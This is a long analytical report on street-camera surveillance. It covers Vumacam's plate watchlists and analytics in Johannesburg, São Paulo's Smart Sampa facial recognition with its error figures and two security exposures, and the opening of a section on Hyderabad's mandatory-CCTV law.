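A subscriber looking for a car can enter its plate in a shared database, where all users see the alerts, or in the subscriber's own private database. Neither database requires a police case number at the time of entry. Kelly de Ricquebourg, who managed Vumacam's software, defended this with the example of an armed robbery that has just happened. A guard can enter the plate and perhaps catch the robbers within ten minutes, while getting a case number from the police can take up to 48 hours.

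The system deletes a plate from the shared database if it still has no case number after 48 hours. This is a sensible compromise, since real emergencies get an immediate response and unsupported entries expire. But two days is long enough to find out where somebody lives and works, and outsiders can't check how thoroughly the system deletes entries. A regulator would also want to know whether a user can enter the same plate again on the third day.

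When the Pulitzer Center described the private databases in 2022, a subscriber could add any plate for any reason and keep it there without a case number. Other companies can see a bad entry on the shared list and might question it. On a private list, only the subscriber's own managers could stop a jealous employee or a client with a grudge from misusing it.

Most people in Johannesburg who can afford a car drive everywhere, so following a plate comes close to following a person. Vumacam's spokesperson, Cathryn Pearman, accepted that criminals illegally track activists, journalists and business people, sometimes with fatal results, but maintained that nobody could use Vumacam's technology to put an individual under surveillance. This is hard to reconcile with the product's main selling point, its ability to follow one car from camera to camera across the city. Neither Kwet nor the Pulitzer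 Center named a driver whom guards had stopped because of a malicious or mistaken entry, so misuse of the lists is feared but not documented.

### Documented uses

The anomaly alerts the reporters saw were mostly trivial. The software flagged a man for running, a woman for standing in a hallway while texting, and another woman for walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three alerts, so the human check worked as intended, but a stranger had still examined these people for doing something ordinary.

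An older iSentry report, which Croock's fibre company had posted online, gives a better idea of who gets flagged. It covers the day shift of 14 October 2014, before Vumacam existed. Kwet counted 14 incidents involving 28 people, all of them black, in suburbs where most residents were white. They included an electrician leaving work, men delivering mail, builders unloading bricks and five people walking together. In several cases the operators notified security and had the people watched closely.

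One shift can't establish that the software is biased, because the result depends on who was outdoors. If half the people on foot that day were black and the software treated everyone alike, the chance of fourteen incidents in a row involving only black people would be about 1 in 16,000. If nine in ten were black, it would be nearly 1 in 4. The second assumption is plausible on a weekday in a rich suburb, where residents drive and the people on foot are often there to work. But even unbiased software would then have reported black workers all day to guards hired by mostly white residents.

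In 2014 James Bowling, who managed security for Parkhurst, told residents that guards would stop and search people who looked out of place and build profiles of frequent visitors. In 2018 Beagle Watch, the firm that had taken over CSS Tactical, published advice on describing suspicious people that drew attention to skin tone and baggy clothing. Analytics flags more people for guards with such instructions to stop, and an alert makes each stop look less arbitrary.

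In 2018, a Vumatel manager told Kwet about a demonstration for an insurer facing an expensive claim over an alleged hit-and-run. Vumacam found footage showing that the claimant had driven through a roadblock into a wall, and the insurer avoided paying. Checking insurance claims is a secondary use of the footage if the cameras' stated purpose is to fight crime. The manager also suggested that insurers might pay for the network, which would make it cheap or free for security firms and police. Vumacam said in 2020 that it did not sell personal data to third parties and did not intend to, according to TechCentral. In 2025, it still listed checking insurance claims among the benefits of CCTV.

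The best-documented use of facial recognition against people not suspected of crimes involved another company, NEC XON, the South African subsidiary of the Japanese firm NEC, a large supplier of facial recognition. In 2016, students across the country, many of them black and poor, protested against university fees. NEC XON collected protesters' faces from photos and videos circulating on WhatsApp and social media and compared them with the universities' databases of student ID photos.

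Jan Erasmus, who runs NEC XON's surveillance business, told the Pulitzer Center that the aim was to find out whether the protesters were students and to prevent damage, which came to an estimated 786 million rand nationally. He said most of those identified were not students. That claim deserves some doubt, because a missing match doesn't prove that someone wasn't a student. The software would also have failed to match a student whose face was blurred or half hidden in a phone video.

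The students had given their photographs to get a university card. No authority could have intervened at the time of the protests, because the Information Regulator did not exist until 1 December 2016 and POPIA was not enforceable until July 2021. During new protests in 2021, police openly filmed students at close range. Erasmus said that NEC XON had not helped the police.

### The charge of digital apartheid

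Under apartheid, black South Africans had to carry passbooks, which the police used to control their movements in areas reserved for whites. Kwet and Thami Nkosi, an organiser with the Right2Know Campaign, a civil rights group, argue that the cameras recreate the passbook in digital form. Nkosi says a black person who enters a suburb with Vumacam cameras will be under surveillance.

The comparison with passbooks is inexact, because the law made only black people carry them, while Vumacam's cameras film everyone who passes, most often the residents who pay for them. But the residents chose to have the cameras, and the guards work for them. Those who have to explain themselves are mostly black people who came to work or were passing through, and they had no part in the decision. The comparison therefore describes who has power over whom better than it describes how the technology operates.

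Private guards also treated black people as suspects without any software. In August 2019 Doreen Morris, a black television presenter, parked on a public street in the suburb of Morningside to send an email. A resident found this suspicious and called a security firm, which called the police. The firm later acknowledged that Morris had done nothing illegal.

Pearman called the passbook comparison a deliberate attempt to mislead the public and create fear, and described the activists' concerns as malicious propaganda. The company says it uses its technology to prevent crime and has neither the capability nor the intention to conduct mass surveillance. In 2020 it said that it collected no personal data, anonymised everything and could not link footage to an individual. However, a number plate that matches a police record can quickly lead to an individual, and Basimanyane and Gandhi read POPIA's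 definition of personal information as covering stored camera footage.

Vumacam told the Pulitzer Center that it did not use facial recognition, considered no supplier's product reliable enough for ethical use, and would not consider adopting it until there was adequate regulation. NEC XON confirmed that the two companies had held tentative talks more than two years earlier, and both said that Vumacam's cameras were unsuitable. Kwet reported in 2019 that Vumacam used BriefCam, a search product with a facial recognition option, but that the company said it had not turned this option on. Nkosi guessed that an unusually large new camera in Rosebank was for facial recognition, but neither investigation found evidence against Vumacam's denial. However, no independent body is required to verify that denial, and the company could later add facial recognition using its existing poles.

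Other fears concern what could happen to the network later. Daily Maverick's *Visual surveillance and weak cyber security, Part One* warned that hackers can often break into online cameras quite easily, and that Hikvision, the Chinese manufacturer of Vumacam's cameras, had a poor security record. The Pulitzer Center pointed to a national biometric database, then under construction, that would hold the face of every resident and foreign visitor. Combined with better street cameras, it could let the government follow anyone. These worries are reasonable, but neither source described such an attack or such tracking on Vumacam's network.

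### What has changed since 2022

The biggest change is in the state's role. TechCentral reported Vumacam's expansion to Tshwane, the municipality around Pretoria, in 2023 and its partnership with Gauteng's government in 2024. The province reportedly spent 124 million rand on its own 960 cameras, which are in townships, business districts, schools and other public places. Access to Vumacam's network adds more than seven times that number.

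In September 2026, after the bodies of nine women were found in Ekurhuleni, the municipality east of Johannesburg, the province publicly offered investigators access to both sets of cameras. Nkosi predicted in 2022 that the state would come to rely on the private network because it could not run such a large one itself. This has now happened, though hunting a suspected murderer is very different from the tracking of activists that Nkosi feared.

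IAPP's *Johannesburg’s CCTV project met with privacy concerns* noted that Vumacam was not registered with the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority in 2019. By 2024, Vumacam's website displayed a registration number. The authority licenses security businesses, but registration doesn't determine who may add a number plate to a list.

### The roads agency's refusal

The Johannesburg Roads Agency was the first public body to obstruct Vumacam. Companies need the agency's permission, called a wayleave, to put a pole on a public pavement. Mabena reports in *JRA appeals order over rollout of CCTV cameras* that the agency granted Vumacam 64 wayleaves between October 2019 and April 2020. It then suspended the process because the city had no public policy on CCTV.

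Vumacam's chief executive, Croock, agreed that there should have been a policy. He told ITWeb that the company had been talking to the city since October 2017 and wanted one as soon as possible. But it did not want to stop building in the meantime, and it took the agency to court.

The agency argued that Vumacam's purpose was to spy on unsuspecting citizens, according to Mungadze's *Johannesburg Road Agency loses CCTV court appeal* (2020). The Citizen's *Vumacam not empowered to approve Jozi’s CCTVs, argues JRA boss* reports that the agency's acting head conceded it had never had the legal power to approve CCTV systems, but did not explain why it had approved 64 applications anyway. Right2Know and the privacy activist Gavin Borrageiro joined the case as friends of the court, outsiders whom a court allows to make arguments. They raised the lack of a law authorising such a network, according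 to *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Another* (2020) by Power & Associates, the law firm that represented them.

The judge ruled for Vumacam on 20 August 2020. He found the suspension unlawful and invalid, gave the agency seven days to decide on the applications, and told it to give reasons for any refusal. As a roads agency, it had no power to refuse a permit in order to protect privacy. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Administrative bodies* (2020), a commercial law firm's note on the case, concludes that public bodies should act only within their own remit.

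The agency missed the deadline and asked for leave to appeal. De Gouveia reports in *Vumacam prevails over JRA once again* that the same judge dismissed the request with costs after a hearing on 28 September.

The Pulitzer Center reports that the court did not decide whether the network violates anyone's privacy, acknowledging that the question was complex. TechCentral reports that the court found Vumacam's compliance with POPIA was not in dispute. The two accounts are compatible if the judge only noted that the agency had not contested compliance, and did not test it. In any case, Vumacam could not yet have faced enforcement under POPIA in August 2020, because the law's grace period had almost a year left.

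The ruling makes sense as administrative law, since few people would want a roads department to decide who may film the public. In practice, it removed the only official check that had slowed the network. By April 2022 no civil society group had brought another case, and Parliament had passed no law specifically on cameras in public spaces.

### A by-law that lasted six months

The city council eventually supplied the rules that both sides had said were missing when it approved a by-law on private CCTV on 21 February 2025, with 15 parties in favour and two against, according to Moyo (2025) in *Court showdown looms over COJ’s CCTV by-law*. The by-law applied to every camera in Johannesburg with a view of public space, including Vumacam's pole-mounted cameras and those on private property, such as a homeowner's gate camera.

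The South African Property Owners Association (SAPOA) went to court first, followed by the campaign groups AfriForum and the Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse (OUTA). Vumacam also objected publicly, complaining that the city had ignored its advice.

| What the by-law required or allowed | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Written approval for each camera, after a preliminary evaluation, renewed every year | OUTA called the process irrational and unworkable; SAPOA found that most of the forms did not exist |
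| Plans, an engineer's signature and fees | OUTA saw a way to raise money for a city in financial trouble |
| A label on each camera with the owner's name and contact details | It would expose the owners' own personal information |
| Storage of footage for a minimum period | It would in effect ban cameras that only show live video |
| Sharing of footage with national and city police only | OUTA and Vumacam said it would cripple neighbourhood efforts against crime |
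| Inspections on private property and confiscation without a court order | OUTA called this an invasion of privacy and an arbitrary taking of property |

The sharing rule would have hurt Vumacam most, because sharing footage with private security companies is its business. Publicly, the company argued, as TechCentral reported it, that the rule would have stopped a mother whose car had been hijacked with her child inside from posting her own camera's footage online to ask who had seen the car. This is a strong objection to the rule as written, but it doesn't apply to a narrower rule that lets victims publish footage of a crime while limiting which companies may search everyone else's movements.

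The by-law was badly designed as a privacy measure. It set a minimum time for keeping footage, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete it. It also required a register of footage extracted in criminal cases, which would have helped an investigator trace a leak. But none of the terms that its opponents described dealt with watchlists, anomaly alerts or searches. It regulated all cameras alike, whether they belonged to a pensioner or fed a city-wide tracking system.

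SAPOA's lawyers also advised that the by-law had no legal effect because the city had not properly published it in the Provincial Gazette. The city said it would oppose SAPOA's case but never filed an affidavit. The council repealed the by-law in early September 2025, days before the hearing, but did not give SAPOA proof until the evening before the hearing. The court ordered the city to pay SAPOA's costs. *Joburg council scraps CCTV by-law after public outcry* (Moyo, 2025) reports that OUTA called the repeal "a victory for common sense" and told the city to fix its potholes. No judge ruled on whether a city has the power to regulate private cameras that film its streets.

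Ekurhuleni has since tried a more modest measure, camera registration. Slater (2026), in *CCTV camera owners have until November 27 to register with Ekurhuleni*, reports that the municipality asked residents, businesses and community groups to submit each camera's location, owner, manager and purpose by November 27. It warned that it might remove cameras whose ownership it could not verify. Cape Town had registered private cameras earlier, and Basimanyane and Gandhi counted 513 registered under its by-laws by 2019.

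A register of this kind would show that a pole belongs to Vumacam, but not which firms rent the feed or what software they run on it, unless the municipality asks for more than the details Slater lists.

### The Information Regulator and the cameras

When Vumacam launched, South Africa had a data protection law, POPIA, but the regulator could not yet enforce it. Jane Duncan, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, told BusinessLIVE (2019) that this was the main problem with the project, because people with concerns had nowhere to take them. By the time POPIA became enforceable in July 2021, the company had thousands of cameras and dozens of subscribers. Mukelani Dimba, the Regulator's head of education, describes the same pattern with AI products in general in *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026), saying that developers tend to invite the Regulator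 in when they are ready to expand, and by then it is too late.

The Regulator's early signals favoured the camera companies. Collen Weapond, one of its five members in 2019, told Kwet that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places. Weapond thought POPIA allowed cameras that protected the people they filmed, because this was in those people's own legitimate interest, and that always-on cameras were also acceptable if intelligent software reduced the amount of recording.

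Basimanyane and Gandhi agree that South African common law gives people little privacy in public. But they argue that anyone who stores identifiable footage must meet all of POPIA's duties, wherever the camera points. They asked the Regulator to set norms for CCTV. Weapond's argument also rests on the assumption that the people filmed benefit from it. That is less clear for the electrician and the builders in the 2014 report than for the residents who hired the guards.

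The Regulator has since taken a firmer line on facial recognition. In September 2026, tender documents showed that the national police wanted body-worn cameras with facial recognition, although no law governed such use (van Rooyen, 2026, *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition*). Within days the Regulator responded that POPIA prohibits this by default (van Rooyen, 2026, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*). "By default" leaves room for exceptions, and the response was a public statement, not an enforcement notice. Even so, it gives Vumacam a good reason to keep its promise about facial recognition, since a private company would struggle to claim more freedom than the police. The response does not address number plates, which are not biometric data.

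Anomaly detection may end up under a different supervisor. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Regulator, complains that South Africa has no national AI policy. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Regulator's first members, argued in November for a separate AI body that would consult the Regulator on data questions (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). A single camera could then fall under both bodies, as well as the authority that licenses security firms.

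It is unclear whether the Information Regulator has ever acted against a private camera network. Mzekandaba's account of the regulator's first decade mentions complaints, assessments and enforcement notices, but no order or fine against Vumacam or a similar company. The nearest known case, which is still open, is against Gauteng's e-government department, not Vumacam. The department offers police the use of Vumacam's cameras.

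A driver who suspects that a security firm has put her plate on a private list can complain to the Regulator. But she would first have to work out which of Vumacam's subscribers did it, and Vumacam would not tell reporters how many subscribers it has.

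## São Paulo: private cameras connected to city facial recognition

The city government of São Paulo, Brazil's largest city, runs a platform called Smart Sampa, and private owners connect their cameras to it. In Johannesburg, by contrast, a private company owns the street cameras and gives the state access. Smart Sampa's software compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people wanted by the courts, so a camera that an apartment building bought to watch its own gate can also be used to search for wanted people.

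Private owners supplied most of the network's growth in 2025. It had 23,000 cameras in about April, about 5,000 of them private, according to ABCD Jornal's *Ricardo Nunes e Orlando Morando apresentam Smart Sampa a prefeitos*. By September it had 40,000, including 20,000 owned by companies, shops, apartment buildings and homes, according to the city government's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*. So about 15,000 of the 17,000 cameras added in those months were private. By October 2026 the network had passed 58,000 cameras, though it is unclear how many the city owns.

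The west zone, which includes some of the city's richest districts, had 11,037 of the 40,000 cameras. The east zone had 8,159, although several times as many people live there. The city chose where to put its own cameras, but private cameras can join the network only where someone has already paid to install them.

### The contract and the companies

Prefeitura de São Paulo's technical specification, *Termo de Referência Smart Sampa*, required one platform to combine the city departments' systems, take in data from private companies and absorb City Câmeras, an older video-sharing scheme. Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that a court had suspended the tender for 20,000 cameras with facial recognition but then let it go ahead, with bidding set for 26 May 2023. The contract is worth 588 million reais and allows fines and other sanctions if the supplier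 breaks its obligations, according to Machado da Costa's *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões* (2026).

A consortium called Smart City operates the platform, which the city launched in 2024. Jornal 24 Horas' *Smart Sampa* (2026) names the original members as CLD, Flama, PK9 and Camerite. CLD began in construction and moved into speed cameras, Flama provides guards and video monitoring, and PK9 manages outsourced staff. SentinelX, which develops the artificial intelligence, replaced Camerite in December 2025. Its founders set it up a month after the city signed the contract.

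The city has no access to the source code, the AI models or the data SentinelX used to train them. It told reporters that it checks whether the system meets the technical requirements, but it does not commission independent audits of the models, despite NIST's advice to test an algorithm before deployment. The city can count how many people its guards wrongly stop, but it would need SentinelX's help to find out why the software flagged them.

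Prodam's *Ficha de Produto Smart Sampa*, a product sheet from the city's IT company, says that besides matching faces, the platform's software looks for missing people, sends alerts about intruders, vandalism and stolen vehicles, and "learns" to recognise patterns of urban behaviour. By November 2025 the city had put 100 cameras on the motorcycles of its municipal guard and the state's military police, and connected 35 buses.

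### How a private owner joins

Gabriel, a Brazilian company, sells street-facing cameras to residents in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. According to its *Apresentação Institucional* (2026), the cameras, called Camaleões ("chameleons"), read number plates day and night and send them to the police automatically, which helps generate alerts and recover stolen vehicles. Gabriel can also check a vehicle's route and history, and search for a stolen car within the area its cameras cover. Customers get a 24-hour telephone line and remote repairs at no extra cost.

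The company's wording suggests that the police receive plate numbers in general, not only those on a list of stolen cars. If so, when a driver parks outside a Gabriel customer's building each night, the police get a record of when she comes home, even if she is neither a customer nor a suspect. It is unclear what Gabriel charges or what data its agreement lets the police keep.

In July 2024, the city's security department, the Secretaria Municipal de Segurança Urbana, invited companies to connect their cameras to Smart Sampa through a public call, *Edital de Chamamento Público* (2024), which includes a model agreement. Any company can apply until July 2028, but it must own the images or have the owners' permission to share them. A firm that stores video for many buildings can therefore connect them all at once. The city had approved 137 companies by November 2025, an average of about 146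 private cameras per company.

Neither party pays the other under the agreement. The company pays for the cameras, the online storage and the sign that marks each camera as part of Smart Sampa. In return, it may advertise that it can connect its customers to the city's system.

Each camera must record in high definition and send live video with a delay of no more than eight seconds. The company must also supply the camera's exact location and keep recordings available for at least seven days. The city then selects cameras using criteria that include picture quality, the local crime rate, the number of people who pass and any analytics built into the camera. It is unclear how many of the private feeds the city runs through facial recognition and how many it only makes available for guards to watch.

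The owner keeps all rights to the images, but the city may view, archive and download them "according to the public interest". The city needs written consent only to use them outside the platform. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice. The agreement sets a minimum period for keeping recordings but no maximum. It says the video is meant to improve urban security and doesn't mention facial recognition, so a building manager who read only the agreement wouldn't learn that the city might check the faces of residents' visitors against a list of wanted people.

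Some camera owners tell the public that they share footage with the city. The supermarket chain Assaí states in its privacy notice (*Aviso de Privacidade*) that it shares images of people and number plates, along with their location, with the city's security department. It refers questions to the Smart Sampa ombudsman, who works for the city. Assaí does not explain in the notice that software may compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist.

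### From an alert to a police station

The watchlist consists mainly of people with outstanding arrest warrants. According to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's first *Relatório de Transparência* (transparency report), when the software finds a match, an alert goes to an operator in the municipal guard, the city's security force. The operator compares the two faces, watches the video and checks that the warrant is still active in a national database run by Brazil's judicial council. If the checks confirm the alert, a patrol goes out to find the person.

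The guards on the street then look at the person and ask for documents. They take the person to a police station if they confirm the match or cannot safely establish who the person is. The state police there make the final identification, with fingerprints if necessary. The rule puts the burden of doubt on the person stopped. Someone who looks like a fugitive will go to the station if he has left his identity card at home, even though showing it might have freed him in minutes.

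The system originally sent an alert when the similarity score reached 90%. The city later raised this to 92%.

### Arrests and mistaken detentions

The city has published results for the first year of facial recognition, split into two periods, from 21 November 2024 to 21 May 2025 and from 22 May to 22 November 2025.

| Outcome | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after a face alert | 1,246 | 1,334 |
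| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a police station and released | 82 | 129 |
| of whom: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| of whom: error in the records | 6 | 5 |
| of whom: problem with the face match | 23 | 36 |

More than 90% of the people stopped were wanted, far above the 14% of alerts that were correct in the hypothetical network. But the São Paulo figures count only people stopped after operators had discarded the alerts they thought were wrong. The results don't include the number of alerts or faces scanned, so outsiders can't work out how often the software itself makes mistakes.

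In both reports, the city states that facial recognition errors led to no arrests. This is true only if "arrest" means a formal arrest at the police station. The guards took 59 people there because of a doubtful or wrong face match, and those people were not free to leave. The Star's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (March 2026) describes "mistaken arrests", which is closer to what most people would call them. The city's explanations include poor reference photographs, identical twins, and strangers who looked alike.

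Outdated warrants caused more than twice as many mistaken detentions as incorrect face matches. Half of the detentions over outdated warrants involved unpaid child or family maintenance, for which a Brazilian judge can jail a debtor. If a father pays what he owes after a judge issues a warrant, the warrant is no longer valid, but it stays active in the national database until the court updates the record. Under the procedure the city describes, if he walks past a camera before then, the software correctly recognises him, and the operator sees the active warrant and sends a patrol. Showing his identity card doesn't help, because it only confirms that he is the man in the photograph. The guards take him to the police station, where an officer checks the court file, finds that the warrant is no longer valid, and releases him.

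São Paulo's city government argues that the trip to the station is necessary because the police can then ask for the database to be corrected. An innocent man therefore loses part of his day, and perhaps his employer's trust, so that the state can update its records. The city said after the first report that it had strengthened its cross-checks against the database, yet these cases rose from 53 to 88. More careful checks against an outdated database will not find the error, so an operator would have to consult the court file before sending the patrol.

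The system also produced more errors as it grew. The share of stops that did not lead to an arrest rose from 7.5% to 10.2%. The city attributes the increase in face-matching errors partly to the growth of its watchlist from about 80,000 faces to 172,000. The higher threshold may well have limited the increase.

The benefits of the expansion are less clear. The network nearly doubled between November 2024 and September 2025, the watchlist more than doubled, and the city scanned many more people, but arrests rose by only 45, or 4%. Arrests may have risen so little because many of the new cameras arrived partway through the second period, the higher threshold probably missed some wanted people, and the guards may already have caught those who were easiest to find.

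### Who the guards stopped

About 94% of those arrested in the second period were men. The warrants included 113 for robbery, 98 for drug trafficking, 90 for theft and 38 for homicide. The largest category was "other", with 595 people, half the total. It includes traffic offences, illegal weapons and unpaid maintenance. The city doesn't say how many of the 595 owed maintenance, which makes it hard to judge how many of those arrested were dangerous fugitives.

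It is unclear from the reports whether the software makes more mistakes with black people. In the second period, the city had no recorded colour for 27 of the 36 people released after a face-matching problem. Of the other nine, four were white, four brown and one black. Even these entries may be wrong, because the city takes them from the warrant, which describes somebody else when the software picks the wrong person. Guards could instead record the colour of the person they stop, as London's police do with false alerts.

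The errors clustered by place. Four police stations in the east zone, at Ponte Rasa, São Mateus, Parque do Carmo and Vila Jacuí, received 16 of the 36 people affected by face-matching errors but only 197 of the 1,198 people arrested. That is one error for every 12 arrests, compared with one for every 50 in the rest of the city. A gap that large should have prompted an investigation. Worse cameras, less careful patrols or more people without documents could all produce it, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

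Facial recognition also located 63 missing people in the second period. The city returned 23 to their families. The other 40 went to a police station to have their cases closed, a procedure the city uses when an adult is well and doesn't want to go home. This is a sensible protection for someone who has left a violent household, as long as the police don't tell her family where they found her.

The cameras also have uses that don't rely on faces. In the same six months, they helped to seize 703 vehicles, mostly motorcycles, and the guards arrested 196 people in connection with those vehicles. By March 2026, The Star reported, the authorities had caught 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 people in the act of committing crimes. A counter outside the control centre, nicknamed the "prisonometer", displays the running total. Prodam's product sheet says the counter demonstrates that crime has fallen,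 but arrests can't show that, so researchers have had to study the effect on crime separately.

### The first exposure: logins in a public repository

On 20 October 2026 the Brazilian news site UOL revealed that anyone could have used the network. According to *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (Crobelatti, 2026), a public online repository had contained 181 logins and passwords for about 11 months. It also held the personal data of more than 6,000 security agents and instructions for reproducing the platform's interface. An outsider could use this material to watch more than 58,000 cameras.

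Many of the cameras were in sensitive places. Jornal 24 Horas lists 1,157 in basic health clinics, 427 in nursery schools, 396 in primary schools, 118 in mental health centres and 80 in hospitals. A UOL reporter waved at four Smart Sampa cameras in Campos Elíseos, in the city centre, and UOL published the resulting images.

The logins also opened SentinelX's own platform, where a user could search by name, taxpayer number or number plate and read police reports. Yet according to both transparency reports, Smart Sampa has no database of its own and stores no personal information except images of wanted or missing people. That may be accurate if the platform fetches its answers from other agencies' databases, but an intruder could still use it to look up somebody's address or car.

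The immediate cause was somebody putting the material online, but weak security made the mistake far more serious. Some logins followed a pattern based on the agents' registration data, so an outsider could guess them. The platform did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, until UOL started asking questions. In 11 months, neither the city nor its supplier took the repository down.

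Prodam, the city's IT company, had described this danger in an undated impact assessment for a new version of the platform. The *Relatório de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* rates security failures that allow unauthorised access as a high risk. It recommends two-factor login, but such an assessment protects people only if someone checks that the operator has followed it.

An expert consulted by UOL also found that some of the channels through which the system receives plate and face sightings did not properly check who was sending them. An intruder might therefore have been able to add a false sighting of a car. No account of the exposure describes a forged sighting, but the state police sent Smart Sampa 407 requests for help with investigations in the second half-year alone, and a defence lawyer could now reasonably question in court whether a particular record is genuine.

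### The city's explanation

The city confirmed the leak but denied that the system had failed. It blamed one municipal guard, Wentz (2026) reported the same day in *Nunes defende Smart Sampa após vazamento e culpa agente da GCM*. The city suspended an employee and began investigating the employee's conduct, according to Lima (2026) in *Prefeitura afasta funcionário após vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa*. It also strengthened the system's security, according to Grandi (2026) in *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa*. The companies in the consortium did not answer reporters' questions before publication.

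Blaming one guard explains how the logins got out, but not why they worked for so long. Any organisation with thousands of users should expect one of them to leak a password eventually, and two-factor login is meant to limit the damage. The city also maintained that the repository contained no mention of passwords, which is hard to reconcile with the 181 that UOL counted and the pictures of its reporter waving.

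Mayor Ricardo Nunes said that there was no record of anyone misusing the system, but the lack of a record doesn't rule out misuse. The search log identifies only the account used, so if a stranger logged in as a guard and followed a woman's car, the search would look like a guard's routine work. The National Human Rights Council, a federal body, likewise said that shared and predictable logins had compromised the audit records. No victim has come forward in the published accounts, but somebody followed like this would have had no way of knowing.

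### The second exposure: partner cameras without a password

Two weeks later, UOL reported another failure, this time in cameras belonging to the private partners. About 17,000 of them had been accessible for five days without a password or any other security check, according to Antonelli (2026), in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa*, published on 3 November. The images included the surroundings of public officials' homes. The Brazilian Report's *São Paulo left the keys to surveillance network lying around* (2026) mentions streets outside homes linked to two former presidents. Magalhães (2026), in *Nova falha no Smart Sampa expõe 17 mil câmeras*, also credits UOL with the discovery, so journalists, not the operator, found both failures.

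The city denied that the camera links were public and again pointed to a leak. It opened an investigation the same day, according to *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos* (Alves, 2026). The denial is compatible with UOL's report, because if a camera's link opens the video without a password, anyone who obtains the link can watch, even if it was never made public.

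The technical cause remains unclear, but the city's 2024 instructions for partners show how such a weakness could arise. In their example, a partner's server must check a digital pass before it hands over the list of cameras, which includes a web address for each live video. The example shows no further check when someone opens an address. A partner who copied it without adding one would have left its cameras open to anyone with the list. A separate technical standard may require that check, and nothing published links the example to the November failure.

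The agreement also makes blame harder to assign. Partners must have security policies and incident response plans, while the city must guarantee the confidentiality and security of the images. The agreement ends automatically if either side fails in its security duties under data protection law. A partner could argue that the exposures had already ended its agreement, and the city would then need a new basis for using the cameras. There is no report of a partner making this argument.

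### Prosecutors, police and the human rights council

The National Human Rights Council reacted most strongly, and by 28 October it had asked for Smart Sampa's suspension. It warned that outsiders could have followed police officers home or identified journalists' sources and lawyers' clients. According to Crobelatti, the council asked São Paulo's state prosecutors to have the system suspended, preserve the access records and seek compensation for collective harm. It also said it would notify federal prosecutors, and recommended a civil inquiry and a lawsuit against the city.

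The council relied partly on its own 2025 resolution on facial recognition in public spaces, which requires security, records that identify individual users, and supervision. But the resolution concerns the states and the Federal District, so the city might argue that it doesn't cover a municipal system. The council also depends on others to carry out its requests. State prosecutors were already considering an inquiry in October, but it is unclear whether they opened one.

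On 13 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026) reported that São Paulo's police had opened an inquiry into failures in Smart Sampa. This is the latest reported official step. A police inquiry can establish who published the logins, but it is less suited to deciding whether the platform's design was adequate, and the police themselves use the platform.

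### The public security exemption

Brazil's general data protection law exempts only processing done "solely" for public security, and Congress has never passed the separate law meant to govern that processing. This is awkward for a network like Smart Sampa, where the same video can serve a shop's own purposes and then a police search.

| Use of the camera | Does the general law apply? |
|---|---|
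| A shop films its entrance to deter theft | Yes |
| Gabriel reads plates and checks a car's route for its customers | Yes, since it is a private company's own service |
| A partner sends its video to Smart Sampa | Arguable, but the agreement commits both sides to the law |
| The city compares faces with arrest warrants | The city could claim the exemption |
| The city uses the video for street maintenance | Yes, since this is not public security |

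The word "solely" weakens any claim that the whole platform is exempt. The city's call to private companies lists the programme's aims as security, the population's well-being and the upkeep of the city, and Assaí's notice repeats them. A system that also reports potholes or rubbish does not operate solely for public security. The city has further weakened the claim by promising, in both transparency reports and every partner agreement, to comply with the data protection law.

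The general law applies even more clearly to the leaked staff records. The names and details of 6,000 agents are an employer's data about the people who use its system, and it is hard to argue that the city held them only to fight crime. The law requires an organisation to notify the authority and the people affected when a breach could cause them significant harm. The city can notify the agents, but not the people whom an intruder watched, because nobody knows who they are.

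The exemption also limits private companies. They may process public security data only under the control of a public body, which must inform the data protection authority, and they may not process the whole of a public security database. Whether SentinelX complies with the second limit depends on how much of the data it can access, which the city would struggle to determine confidently because it can't inspect the code.

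### The data protection authority's record

Brazil's data protection authority can fine a private company up to 50 million reais for each violation. It can't fine a city, but it can order one to correct its practices, delete data or temporarily stop using a database. For systems that fall under the public security exemption, it can still issue opinions and must ask those responsible for impact reports.

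Brazil's data protection authority has shown it will act against a private company that collects biometric data. In January 2025 it stopped the company behind World, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human, from paying Brazilians for their scans. It has not shown the same willingness over street cameras. Ramiro and Cruz found in 2023 that it had issued no guidelines on public security. In the best-known Brazilian case about cameras that analyse faces, a consumer group instead took the São Paulo metro operator ViaQuatro to court.

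It is unclear whether the authority has acted on Smart Sampa's two exposures. The known responses came from the city, the human rights council, prosecutors and the police. The authority could act without first settling the hardest question, whether face matching is exempt. It could start with the 6,000 staff records, or ask the partner companies how their cameras ended up online without a password, because the general law plainly covers a shop that films its own door.

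## India: cameras required by law in Hyderabad and footage stolen in Rajkot

In Hyderabad, the capital of the southern Indian state of Telangana, anyone who runs a large shop, hospital or temple must install cameras and give the police footage on request. The law dates from 2013, before Telangana split from the state of Andhra Pradesh. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the government justified the law by citing repeated terrorist attacks, and that the assembly passed it during a walkout by the main opposition party over an unrelated dispute about ministers.

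### The duty to install cameras

The *Telangana Public Safety (Measures) Enforcement Act, 2013* applies to any place where 100 or more people are likely to gather at one time. These places include commercial and industrial premises, places of worship, schools, hospitals, sports complexes, and railway and bus stations, and the government can add others. Whoever runs such a place must control access, put cameras at entrances, exits and parking areas, and store the video for 30 days.

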